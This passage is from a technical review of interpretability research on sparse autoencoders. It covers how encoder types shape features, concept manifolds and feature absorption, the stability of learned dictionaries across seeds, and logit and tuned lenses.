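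The result is compatible with neighbouring features never firing on the same token, because they can fire on different tokens within a 256-token block. For example, features for different colours may all fire in a passage about painting, but each on a different token.

Finally, the researchers examined the overall shape of the cloud of decoder directions. The 100 largest eigenvalues of its covariance matrix fell off roughly as a power of their rank, whereas they would be about equal if the directions were spread evenly. The exponent was −0.24 at layer 0, −0.47 at layer 12 and −0.25 at layer 24. An exponent of −0.47 makes the 100th eigenvalue about 11% of the first, while −0.24 makes it about a third. The eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix fell off more slowly.

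The paper suggests that the middle layers may compress information into fewer directions. But each feature is one point in the cloud, however often it fires, so the cloud's shape also depends on how many features the SAE has for each subject. The results on clustering within the cloud are hard to use because the paper defines "clustering entropy" so that a higher value means more clustering, but reports both strong clustering and reduced clustering entropy in the middle layers.

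### The shape that each encoder assumes

Feature codes depend on the encoder as well as the decoder directions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every type of encoder assumes that concepts have a certain shape. On this account, a feature can respond to one concept and nothing else only if the region of activation space where it fires can match the concept's shape.

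In a ReLU encoder, a feature fires when a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates exceeds a threshold, so it fires for exactly the activations on one side of a flat boundary. A JumpReLU encoder also gives a flat boundary, because it sets feature strengths below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A TopK encoder keeps only the $k$ highest scores, so whether a feature fires depends on the other features' scores, and the region where it fires can consist of several wedge-shaped pieces.

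Hindupur and colleagues designed a fourth encoder, SpaDE, which stores a point in activation space for each feature and measures the squared distance from the input to each point. A function called sparsemax converts these distances into feature strengths that add up to 1. Closer points get higher strengths, and points that are too far away get exactly zero. For example, with a scale factor of 1, squared distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 3 give strengths of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

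| Encoder | Where a feature fires | Concepts it suits | Active features per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Linearly separable | Varies |
| JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Linearly separable | Varies |
| TopK | Where its score ranks among the top $k$ | Separable by angle, with equal dimension | At most $k$ |
| SpaDE | Near its stored point | Separable by distance | Varies |

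To test these predictions, Hindupur and colleagues trained all four types on clusters of points in a plane, some near the origin and some farther out. A straight line could separate the outer clusters from the rest, but not the inner ones. They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features reached 1 for an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 for an inner one. TopK features did somewhat poorly on both, while SpaDE features reached 1 on both.

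The codes differed just as much. Under ReLU and JumpReLU, three of the concepts had such similar codes that a clustering algorithm merged them. TopK mixed pairs of concepts. SpaDE kept all the concepts apart but split one in two. Every encoder received the same points, so whether two concepts looked alike depended on the encoder.

A second test used five clusters of dimension 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 in a 128-dimensional space. TopK uses the same number of features, $k$, for every input, and it explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other encoders used more features for the higher-dimensional clusters.

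The differences were smaller in trained networks. In the vision model DINOv2, codes from all four encoders separated ten classes of images, although SpaDE had the most selective individual features. In small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, all four gave different parts of speech distinct codes, but only SpaDE avoided features that fired for several parts of speech.

SpaDE had an advantage in the toy tests because the data formed compact clusters and SpaDE assumes concepts are separated by distance. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim it is best in general. In a later study of Llama-3.1-8B, a SpaDE dictionary explained about 62% of the variance in the activations, below the 85% that the study required of its main SAEs.

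### Concepts as regions

Several features together can pick out a concept that no single feature can. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of inputs and ask when ReLU features can isolate it. This depends on the set's convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains it. Leaving aside sets that only just touch, one feature can isolate a concept exactly when the concept's hull doesn't overlap the hull of all other inputs. A group of features that must all fire together can isolate it exactly when the concept's hull contains none of the other inputs.

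A single ReLU feature cannot isolate a cluster surrounded by others, but a group of features that must all fire can, because each feature can exclude the neighbours on one side. Neither can isolate a ring around another cluster, because the ring's convex hull includes the cluster in the middle. But a group where only one feature needs to fire can cover the ring piece by piece.

On synthetic data, combining features raised F1 for a surrounded cluster from 0.405 with one ReLU feature to 0.887 with seven, and from 0.441 with one TopK feature to 0.958 with three. With ReLU SAEs, 13 of 15 other concepts (ten image classes and five Yelp star ratings) also scored highest with several features. But across both types of SAE, a single TopK feature gave the best score for 12 of the 15, probably because competition from other features already gives it extra boundaries. Where a TopK feature fires therefore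 depends on the other features as well as its own encoder weights.

Encoders can also make concepts look hierarchical when they are not. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on partly overlapping clusters, none of which contained another. For each cluster, they found the region where all the features shared by its points fired. The regions for inner clusters covered 92–95% of their neighbours farther out, while the regions for outer clusters covered 70–73% of their neighbours farther in. The inner concepts therefore looked like parents of the outer ones. A ReLU feature fires on one side of a flat boundary, and if that is the outward side and includes an inner cluster, it also includes everything beyond that cluster.

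They then examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on a spelling task with nested concepts, since every word that begins with "st" also begins with "s". For each prefix, they chose the most selective feature that fired on at least 70% of tokens with that prefix. This feature closely matched the letter in only 5% of SAE-letter combinations. The feature for "b", for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". Of 58,104 nested pairs of prefixes, only 0.8% kept the correct nesting, while in 39% the same feature was chosen for both prefixes.

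In one TopK SAE, the feature for "s" missed 682 tokens that begin with "s". A feature for fragments of "st" fired on 306 of these, but it also fired on "estanding", which begins with "e". In TopK SAEs, the feature for the letter usually had a positive score on the tokens it missed, but other features outranked it. A concept may therefore be present in the activation even when its feature is missing from the code.

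### Before and after sparse encoding

In *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the same inputs before and after encoding, using prompts about months, weekdays and chemical elements in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They reduced both the activations and the codes to 50 dimensions with UMAP, a nonlinear method designed to keep neighbouring points close together, and then looked for dense clusters.

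Encoding reduced the number of clusters or left it unchanged in seven of the nine combinations of model and concept. The average dimension within clusters rose in eight according to the paper's table, though the number given in its text is seven. The total distance linking the cluster centres also fell in eight combinations. For months in GPT-2, it fell from 197 to 101. The arrangement of the centres also changed. Sun and colleagues conclude that encoding merges similar features and compresses the overall structure, but separates the contents of each cluster more clearly.

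The last claim is based on the average number of disconnected pieces per cluster, which rose in seven of the nine cases. But multiplying that average by the number of clusters gives nearly the same total before and after encoding. For months in Pythia, the total is 480 both times, and in no case does it change by more than about 7%. The average seems to have risen because there are fewer clusters to divide the pieces among. The fall in total distance is also hard to interpret, because UMAP maps the activations and the codes separately and doesn't preserve distances between clusters.

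Sun and colleagues also claim that greater separation between clusters causes better reconstruction. They moved the clusters of codes in steps and found that larger steps increased the distance between the centres and reduced the reconstruction error, with correlations from −0.89 to −0.97. But they chose the direction of each step largely to reduce that error, so we would expect the error to fall even if separation had no effect. SAEs with a penalty on feature strengths tend to make the strengths too small, and increasing them would both move the clusters apart and improve the reconstruction. Testing the causal claim would require separating the clusters without using the reconstruction error to choose the direction.

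### Spanning a curve or tiling it

Concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, age or colour, often lie along a curve or surface in activation space, called a concept manifold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) began by confirming, without using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), that such manifolds exist in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved an activation along the temperature curve, the probabilities of words describing temperature changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the curve.

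An SAE can represent a curve by spanning it. If the curve lies in a plane, two suitable directions can describe every point on it, with strengths that change smoothly along the curve. The SAE can also tile the curve, with each feature covering one stretch, like the 12 features around the circle.

Bhalla and colleagues prove a condition for the first case. Suppose a manifold lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace, and some group of $k$ decoder directions spans that subspace. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary. If

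$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

and the reconstruction error is small, an ideal sparse decoder represents the whole manifold with that one group, with an error of the same order. For a curve in a plane, every pair of directions must have a cosine between −1/3 and 1/3. A dictionary that tiles the curve with closely spaced directions violates this condition. The theorem also assumes ideal decoding, whereas an SAE's encoder computes its strengths in a single step.

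Bhalla and colleagues tested the theory on sums of known shapes, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and helices, in 128 dimensions. TopK SAEs came closest to spanning each shape when they used about four active features per input. With fewer active features, unrelated groups of features represented different parts of a shape. With more, many redundant features fired at every point and no small group described the whole shape, a pattern they call dilution.

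They also found dilution in Llama. They trained five types of SAE, including ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK, and for each manifold added features one at a time, choosing the most useful first. The variance explained kept rising well past the number of features that the manifold's dimension would require. Individual features responded to limited, overlapping stretches of the manifold. On the manifold of calendar years, some features followed the decade, while others followed the last digit, firing once every ten years and so covering several separate parts of the curve.

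Because of tiling, decoder cosines are unreliable for finding the features that belong to one manifold. Distant tiles can point in opposite directions, and features that span a plane can be orthogonal. Bhalla and colleagues instead used an Ising model, a model from physics for variables with two states. With $s_i = 1$ if feature $i$ fires and $-1$ otherwise, the probability of a pattern of active features is

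$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The terms $h_i$ account for how often each feature fires. After accounting for all the other features, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if features $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Features that span a manifold should have positive couplings, and features that tile it without overlap should have negative ones. A strong coupling of either sign suggests that two features belong to the same manifold, whereas a similarity score based only on joint firing would miss features that tile it.

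In a comparison of five measures on the top three features for each of colours, weekdays and temperature, Ising couplings and the probability that one feature fires given that another does grouped the features correctly, but decoder cosines and the correlation of feature strengths did not. The test was small, with nine features chosen with the help of labels. On a whole dictionary, without labels, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

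Bhalla and colleagues also plotted weekdays and colours, using three features for each. Projecting the activations onto the space spanned by the three features' decoder directions showed the continuous shape better than plotting the feature strengths or the partial reconstructions. So a group of features can locate the part of activation space that contains a manifold even when the feature strengths distort the manifold's shape.

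### Dictionaries made of blocks

An alternative is to build the groups into the dictionary. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace single features with blocks of $b$ directions. If $z_g$ is the list of strengths for block $g$ and $D_g$ contains its directions as rows, the reconstruction is

$$\hat x = \sum_{g \text{ active}} z_g D_g.$$

The method limits the number of active blocks, but an active block can use all its directions freely. It also allows negative strengths, which ordinary SAEs don't. Without them, the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ could represent only a quarter of a circle centred on the origin.

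The encoder activates a block based on the length of $z_g$, which measures how strongly the concept is present. The position of $z_g$ within the block gives the concept's value. Rotating the axes inside a block doesn't change the length of $z_g$ or the reconstruction, provided the strengths rotate to match. The individual directions have no meaning of their own, so one should compare blocks as whole subspaces.

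Fel and colleagues tested three versions on sums of known shapes. They matched each shape to one block, which recovered 93–97% of the variance in the shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. The gap is partly due to the scoring, because each SAE feature is a single direction, which can capture at most half the variance of a uniform circle. Grouping the SAE's features before scoring them would make the comparison fairer.

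The methods can also be compared by how many bits they need to describe an activation to a given accuracy. The total covers the list of active units, their strengths, the remaining error and a share of the bits needed to describe the dictionary. Blocks shorten the list of active units. Listing 12 active features out of 3,000 takes about 110 bits, while listing 4 active blocks out of 1,000, each with three directions, takes about 35. In the vision model DINOv3, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. Blocks with up to 16 directions used only about three on average, according to a measure that, like the participation ratio, mainly counts directions with high variance.

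In the image classifier InceptionV1, earlier researchers had found neurons and SAE features that each detect curves at a narrow range of orientations. A single block responded to all orientations and represented them as one loop, so these activations can also be described without dividing them into separate detectors. In DINOv3, one block tracked how brightly the sun lit an object and another tracked its shadow, across 12 different 3D models.

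These results all come from vision models. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would fit language poorly if applied directly, just as single directions fit manifolds poorly. They expect a different kind of unit to work better where concepts are hierarchical or overlap.

### What reconstruction error leaves out

If an SAE reconstructs activations perfectly, the reconstructions have the same geometry as the activations, but this places little constraint on the codes. A dictionary with a few features that span a curve can have the same reconstruction error as one with dozens of features that tile it, even though the distances between codes are very different in the two. All the main SAEs in the Llama study explained more than 85% of the variance but spread each manifold over many overlapping features.

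An SAE can also lose a concept while keeping reconstruction error low. In the earlier example with activations $(50, \pm 20, \pm 1)$, the third coordinate represented the concept. An SAE that reconstructs the first two coordinates and ignores the third explains 99.75% of the variance, but its reconstructions don't distinguish the concept's two values.

Reconstruction error matters most for small distances. If every reconstruction lies within $\varepsilon$ of its activation, the distance between two reconstructions differs from the distance between their activations by at most $2\varepsilon$. A change of that size hardly matters for inputs that are far apart, but it can change which inputs are nearest to each other. If an SAE explains 85% of the variance, its typical error is $\sqrt{0.15}$, or 39%, of an activation's typical distance from the mean. Averaging over many inputs may cancel some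 of the error, but not if the SAE consistently omits the same direction.

Reconstruction error can't show which type of dictionary is best either. In the experiments on DINOv3, reconstruction improved with more blocks, more active blocks and larger blocks, so the largest and least sparse dictionary would always have the lowest error.

A better test of a reconstruction is whether it keeps the information needed for a particular purpose. Fel and colleagues estimated how much variance a reconstruction must explain to do this by rounding DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and testing fixed linear probes on them. Image classification and segmentation barely got worse until the variance explained fell to about 80%, but depth estimation needed about 90% to keep 95% of its accuracy. These thresholds may not apply to SAEs, because rounding spreads error over many directions, while an SAE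 may lose one concept entirely and preserve the rest. It is safer to run the probe for the concept of interest on the SAE's own reconstructions.

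## Would a different dictionary show the same features?

The dictionary an SAE learns depends on its random starting weights and on how many features the researcher allows. Peng and colleagues gave conditions under which only one dictionary fits, but trained SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, so several dictionaries may fit about equally well. If two concepts have separate features in one dictionary and share features in another, whether they count as distinct depends on the dictionary as well as the language model.

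### Two runs on the same data

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights.

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the features of two dictionaries must be matched before they can be compared. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the features of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder vectors (the rows of $W_e$). They counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

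Only 42% of the features were shared between SAEs trained with different seeds, and only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Training more SAEs raised the share of features with a match, but slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and predictions of where it fired, based on its written description, scored 0.87 out of 1. The algorithm had paired it with a feature for single characters inside longer words. A clear description therefore doesn't show that a feature would reappear in another run.

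Overlap fell when the dictionary was larger or more features were active at once, and rose with longer training. It also depended on the type of SAE. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined this with many more runs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other runs contained a close decoder direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if in at most 5%.

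| SAE type | Active features per input | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

ReLU SAEs were the most stable but reconstructed activations less well at a similar sparsity. Worse reconstruction doesn't fully explain their stability, because the ReLU SAE with 91 active features explained almost the same variance as the TopK SAE with 32. More training didn't eliminate the instability in TopK, where the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

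An SAE can also reconstruct activations well before its features have settled. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. One type, BatchTopK, limits the number of active features across a whole batch instead of for each input. On Gemma-2-2B, its reconstruction was close to the reference by 25–50 million tokens. But by Paulo and Belrose's rule, only 2% of its features matched the reference at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

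It's hard to tell how much of the remaining gap is due to the amount of data, because the comparison doesn't include a second 500-million-token run, which would show how high the overlap could get. The runs also seem to have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different. Different seeds would probably have reduced the overlap further.

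### Different directions in the same subspace

Two dictionaries can share no features and still describe the same part of activation space. Suppose activations vary within a plane. One dictionary has three directions, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and the other has directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both can reconstruct every point in the plane exactly with non-negative strengths. But the closest directions from different dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none of the features count as shared.

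Two concepts can look more similar in one of these dictionaries than in the other. In the first run, inputs at 0 and 120 degrees have the codes $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, with a cosine of 0. In the second run, each of these inputs lies halfway between two directions, so the codes are $(1,0,1)$ and $(1,1,0)$, with a cosine of 0.5. The reconstructions have a cosine of −0.5 in both runs.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that something like this happens in real SAEs. In an artificial dataset, they placed 80 features in general directions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the first group in nearly every run, but features from the second group reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

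In GPT-2, the unstable features occupied fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones (59–65% of the total, compared with about 80%). The main directions of the unstable features in one run described the unstable features from other runs almost as well as those from the same run. This supports the idea of a shared subspace, but the result would be more striking if the subspace were small, because a random 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of a vector's squared length on average. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that the mechanism may not account for every unstable feature.

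Removing unstable features also did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions than removing a quarter as many stable features. Unstable features fired less often, and 39% of their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable features.

### Larger dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called stitching to separate two effects of changing the dictionary's size. The method adds features from a larger SAE, one at a time, to a smaller SAE trained on the same GPT-2 layer. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacks. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already has that information and the stitched SAE counts it twice.

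A feature's cosine similarity to the nearest decoder direction in the smaller SAE predicted fairly well whether adding it would help. With SAEs of 768 and 1,536 features, additions with a cosine below 0.7 usually helped. A feature for the phrase "make sure", for example, had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE. Adding all the features below the threshold reduced the squared error by almost 10%. For two Gemma SAEs, the threshold was about 0.4, so a fixed cosine threshold doesn't give comparable counts of new features in different models.

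The features above the threshold could replace similar ones in the smaller SAE. Some resembled several of the smaller SAE's features, which suggests that the larger SAE had combined them. Leask and colleagues give the example of three shapes in three colours. A small dictionary can have one feature for each colour and one for each shape, so each object activates two features. A larger dictionary can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", so each object activates only one. Training for sparsity favours the combined features, although they add no new information.

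In the small dictionary, a blue square and a blue circle share one of their two active features, so their codes have a cosine of 0.5. In the large dictionary they share none, so the cosine is 0. If the colours and shapes have orthogonal directions of equal length, the decoder directions for "blue square" and "blue circle" still have a cosine of 0.5, so in this case the decoder retains the similarity that the codes lose.

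Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four per direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

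The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so it left much of the typical feature unexplained. The parts it found aren't necessarily basic units either, because a meta-SAE of another size could divide the same features differently. The results are good evidence that many features in large SAEs overlap with simpler ones, but they don't identify a correct set of simple features.

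Leask and colleagues found that 94% of features had a counterpart in another SAE of the same size, a much higher share than Paulo and Belrose found. But Leask's team used ReLU SAEs, compared only decoder directions and let several features share a counterpart, so the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing.

### Splitting, absorption and the number of concepts

Feature splitting occurs when a broad feature in one dictionary becomes several narrower ones in another. *A is for Absorption* describes an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". Counting features would give two concepts here, while a coarser dictionary might give one. Both counts are reasonable, and a probe that combines the two features can still detect the letter.

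Absorption is harder to notice. Another SAE had a feature that seemed to detect tokens starting with "s", but it didn't fire on "short", and a feature for the word "short" fired instead. The cosine similarity between this feature's decoder direction and a probe for the letter was only about a fifth of the main feature's, but the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with s" to the activation. Removing the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but removing only the part perpendicular to the probe's direction had no significant effect.

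Absorption happens because it lets the SAE use one fewer active feature. "Short" always starts with "s", so one feature can represent both the word and its first letter. In a toy model with four orthogonal concepts, one of which occurred only together with another, the SAE still learned four features, but the decoder direction for the narrower concept became the sum of both concepts' directions. If the two parts are equal, that sum has a cosine of 0.71 with the broader concept's direction.

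The relationships between features can therefore be wrong even when the number of features is right. In the earlier example, the "dog" feature fired only where the "animal" feature did, which gave an overlap coefficient of 1. If "dog" absorbs "animal", the "animal" feature stops firing on dogs and the coefficient falls to 0. The two features then look mutually exclusive, although every dog is an animal. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, and the researchers found it in every language-model SAE they tested.

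### Features from a network that has learned nothing

Changing the seed or size changes the dictionary but leaves the language model fixed. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) varied the language model instead. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of them. Some versions had entirely random weights, and another kept the trained token embeddings.

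Heap and colleagues mainly measured how well automatic descriptions predict a feature's activity. A language model writes a description from examples, and a language model then judges whether the feature fires on highlighted tokens in other examples. They also measured the variance explained and the cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions. In many settings, particularly in the larger models, the random and trained versions scored similarly on all of these measures. As a check, they fed the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, and the description scores fell to about chance.

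In the smallest models, however, descriptions of features from random networks scored noticeably worse. The features also differed in the variety of tokens that activate them. In trained models, this variety grew with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, while features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. Such features are easy to describe, which may explain the high scores.

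Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that language already has sparse structure, which random layers preserve. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, a sum with the same sparse strengths $z$ but new directions. The second is that random layers create sparse structure themselves. When they passed Gaussian noise through a small random MLP, the output was almost as easy to reconstruct sparsely as the output for inputs built from sparse features. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in transformers.

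These results mean that a high average description score can't establish that training produced the features, but they don't show that SAEs for trained models find only superficial features. Stability may be a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, few features were stable, although the descriptions could still score well. That comparison covers only one small model, so it would be useful to repeat it on the larger models where the description scores were most alike.

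### Comparing two models through unequal dictionaries

These problems get worse when each model has its own SAE. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares Pythia-70M with Mamba-130M. Mamba is a state-space model, which compresses all earlier text into a fixed-size state instead of using attention to look back at it.

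The Pythia dictionary had 32,768 features, 64 times the number of dimensions in its layer, and the Mamba dictionary had 12,288, or 16 times. For each Mamba feature, Nagaraj and colleagues looked for the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard similarity over 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They report that 99.98% of Mamba features were strongly aligned with a Pythia feature, and see this as preliminary support for the idea that different architectures learn the same concepts.

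"Strongly aligned" meant a similarity above 0.35, and the highest value for any feature was only 0.41. If two features fire equally often, a similarity of 0.41 means each fires on 58% of the tokens where the other does. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the range of values, and acknowledge that they had no null distribution to compare it with.

Without a baseline, even the high percentage is hard to interpret. A Pythia feature that fired on every token would have a similarity of 0.38 with any Mamba feature that fired on 38% of tokens, whatever either of them represented. Each Mamba feature also had 32,768 possible partners, and taking the best of so many raises the score. Comparing each feature with random sets of tokens of the same size would help rule out these other explanations for a high score.

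Nagaraj and colleagues also draw conclusions from the few features that matched less well. One Mamba feature fired on slashes in web addresses, hyphens in school grades and capital letters in foreign words, while its closest Pythia feature fired only on the line break after a time in a table. They suggest that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine unrelated patterns. But a smaller dictionary could have the same effect, because it has fewer features to divide among the patterns. They acknowledge this confound but argue that the way the patterns are mixed points to the architecture as the cause. That conclusion seems too quick when one dictionary is 2.7 times the size of the other.

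A fairer comparison would use SAEs of the same type and size for both models, with several seeds for each. The overlap between two SAEs for the same model would then show how much agreement to expect when the activations are identical. If two Mamba dictionaries shared only 40% of their features, a similar figure between Mamba and Pythia would not be evidence that the models differ.

### Stable dictionaries and useful ones

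Gerasimov and colleagues describe several attempts to make SAEs more consistent. Archetypal SAEs anchor the dictionary's directions to points derived from the data. Another method orders the features and trains increasingly long initial portions of the list to reconstruct the activation, which makes it harder for features to swap roles.

Gerasimov and colleagues built a stable dictionary by pooling features from several runs, removing near-duplicates and keeping the 16,384 that were most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, so in this setting stability meant little loss in reconstruction, though it did require training several SAEs first. The further training made some features less stable, which suggests that directions specific to one run can help reconstruction.

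Stability alone doesn't show that a dictionary is correct. Starting every run from the same weights would make the features more alike without making them more faithful to the model. A method that restricts the possible dictionaries can have the same effect if the restriction is wrong. It is more informative when a feature doesn't reappear, because this shows that the data and the training method did not determine it.

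Others question whether there has to be a single correct dictionary. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as a useful way of dividing activation space, not a list of the features the model truly uses. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task. When they used single features to classify text, the best size varied between datasets.

This is a reasonable position for someone who wants to detect or remove a concept, because they can measure success directly. It gives less support to claims about how many concepts a model has or which of them are distinct. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility whenever a study is about individual features. To check the similarity of two concepts, a researcher would recompute it with other seeds and dictionary sizes, and treat a result that changes as a property of the dictionary.

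## What does concept geometry look like from the output side?

A language model's unembedding matrix has a fixed direction for each token, so researchers can compare two activations by the token scores they produce, without training anything else. An SAE's dictionary, by contrast, can change from one training run to the next.

### Distance between logit vectors

Take two final activations, after the final normalisation, and let $\delta$ be the difference between them. If $W$ is the unembedding matrix and $u_y$ is its row for token $y$, the squared distance between the two logit vectors is

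$$\|W\delta\|^2 = \delta^\top W^\top W \delta = \sum_y (u_y^\top \delta)^2.$$

Steps of equal length in activation space can cover very different distances in logit space, where distance is the square root of the summed squared changes in all token scores. Suppose one step raises half of 50,000 token scores by 0.1 and lowers the other half by 0.1. It covers a distance of about 22 in logit space. Another step, equally long in activation space, raises one token's score by 1, lowers another's by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. It covers only about 1.4.

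The final normalisation usually includes a learned scaling of each coordinate. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) multiplies this scaling into the unembedding matrix, so that one matrix describes the whole linear part of the readout. The rest of the normalisation discards the activation's length, so two activations that differ only in length have the same logits.

Adding a constant to every logit changes the distance but not the probabilities. We can remove this shift by subtracting the mean logit, which amounts to replacing each $u_y$ with $u_y - \bar u$. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the squared distance becomes

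$$\sum_y \big((u_y - \bar u)^\top \delta\big)^2 = V\,\delta^\top \Sigma\,\delta,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors.

This is the causal inner product of Park, Choe and Veitch, applied to activations instead of unembedding vectors. Their estimate measures two reading directions by $r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r'$ and converts each reading direction into a steering direction $s = \Sigma^{-1} r$. For two steering directions,

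$$s^\top \Sigma\, s' = r^\top \Sigma^{-1}\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1} r' = r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r'.$$

The angle between two steering directions, measured in centred logits, is therefore the same as the angle between the matching reading directions under the causal inner product. Only the lengths differ, by a factor of $\sqrt V$. The match depends on the choice to set the free scale factors to 1.

In the four-word example of "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", the steering direction for gender is $(4,-4)$ and the one for language is $(0,4)$. Their Euclidean cosine is −0.71. Steering along the gender direction changes the four logits by $(0,4,0,4)$, and steering along the language direction changes them by $(0,0,4,4)$. These changes have a cosine of 0.5. Centring each change by subtracting its mean gives $(-2,2,-2,2)$ and $(-2,-2,2,2)$, which have a cosine of 0. Anyone who compares concepts by their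 logits should therefore centre them first.

Even centred logits give every token equal weight, however unlikely it is. Two activations can be far apart because their logits differ on thousands of unlikely tokens, even when they give nearly the same probabilities to the few likely next tokens. The geometry based on KL divergence avoids this by weighting tokens by their probability.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

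The distance formula applies to final activations, but most concepts of interest form in earlier layers. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the final normalisation and unembedding matrix to their activations anyway. This works reasonably well near the output, where few layers remain to change the activation. It tends to fail in early layers, where the same information may lie along other directions.

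*J-Space* (2026) gives a small example from Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt mentions the animal that spins webs and stops just before saying what it has. The logit lens gives generic continuations such as "been" and "not" at the lower layers. "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) first applies a matrix and a constant offset to the activation, with a separate pair for each layer, trained so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final prediction. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested this lens on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In roughly the first third of the layers, its token directions had a cosine of about 0.9 with those of the logit lens, and removing the offset made the two lenses' readouts almost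 identical. The tuned lens predicted better in these layers, but its advantage came from an offset that is the same for every input.

In later layers, the tuned lens tended to skip to the answer. One prompt required the model to think of Mars and then give its colour. The lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward (on a scale where 100 is the last layer) and mostly missed the intermediate step, Mars. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's output, so it can use any clue to the answer, even before the model has worked it out.

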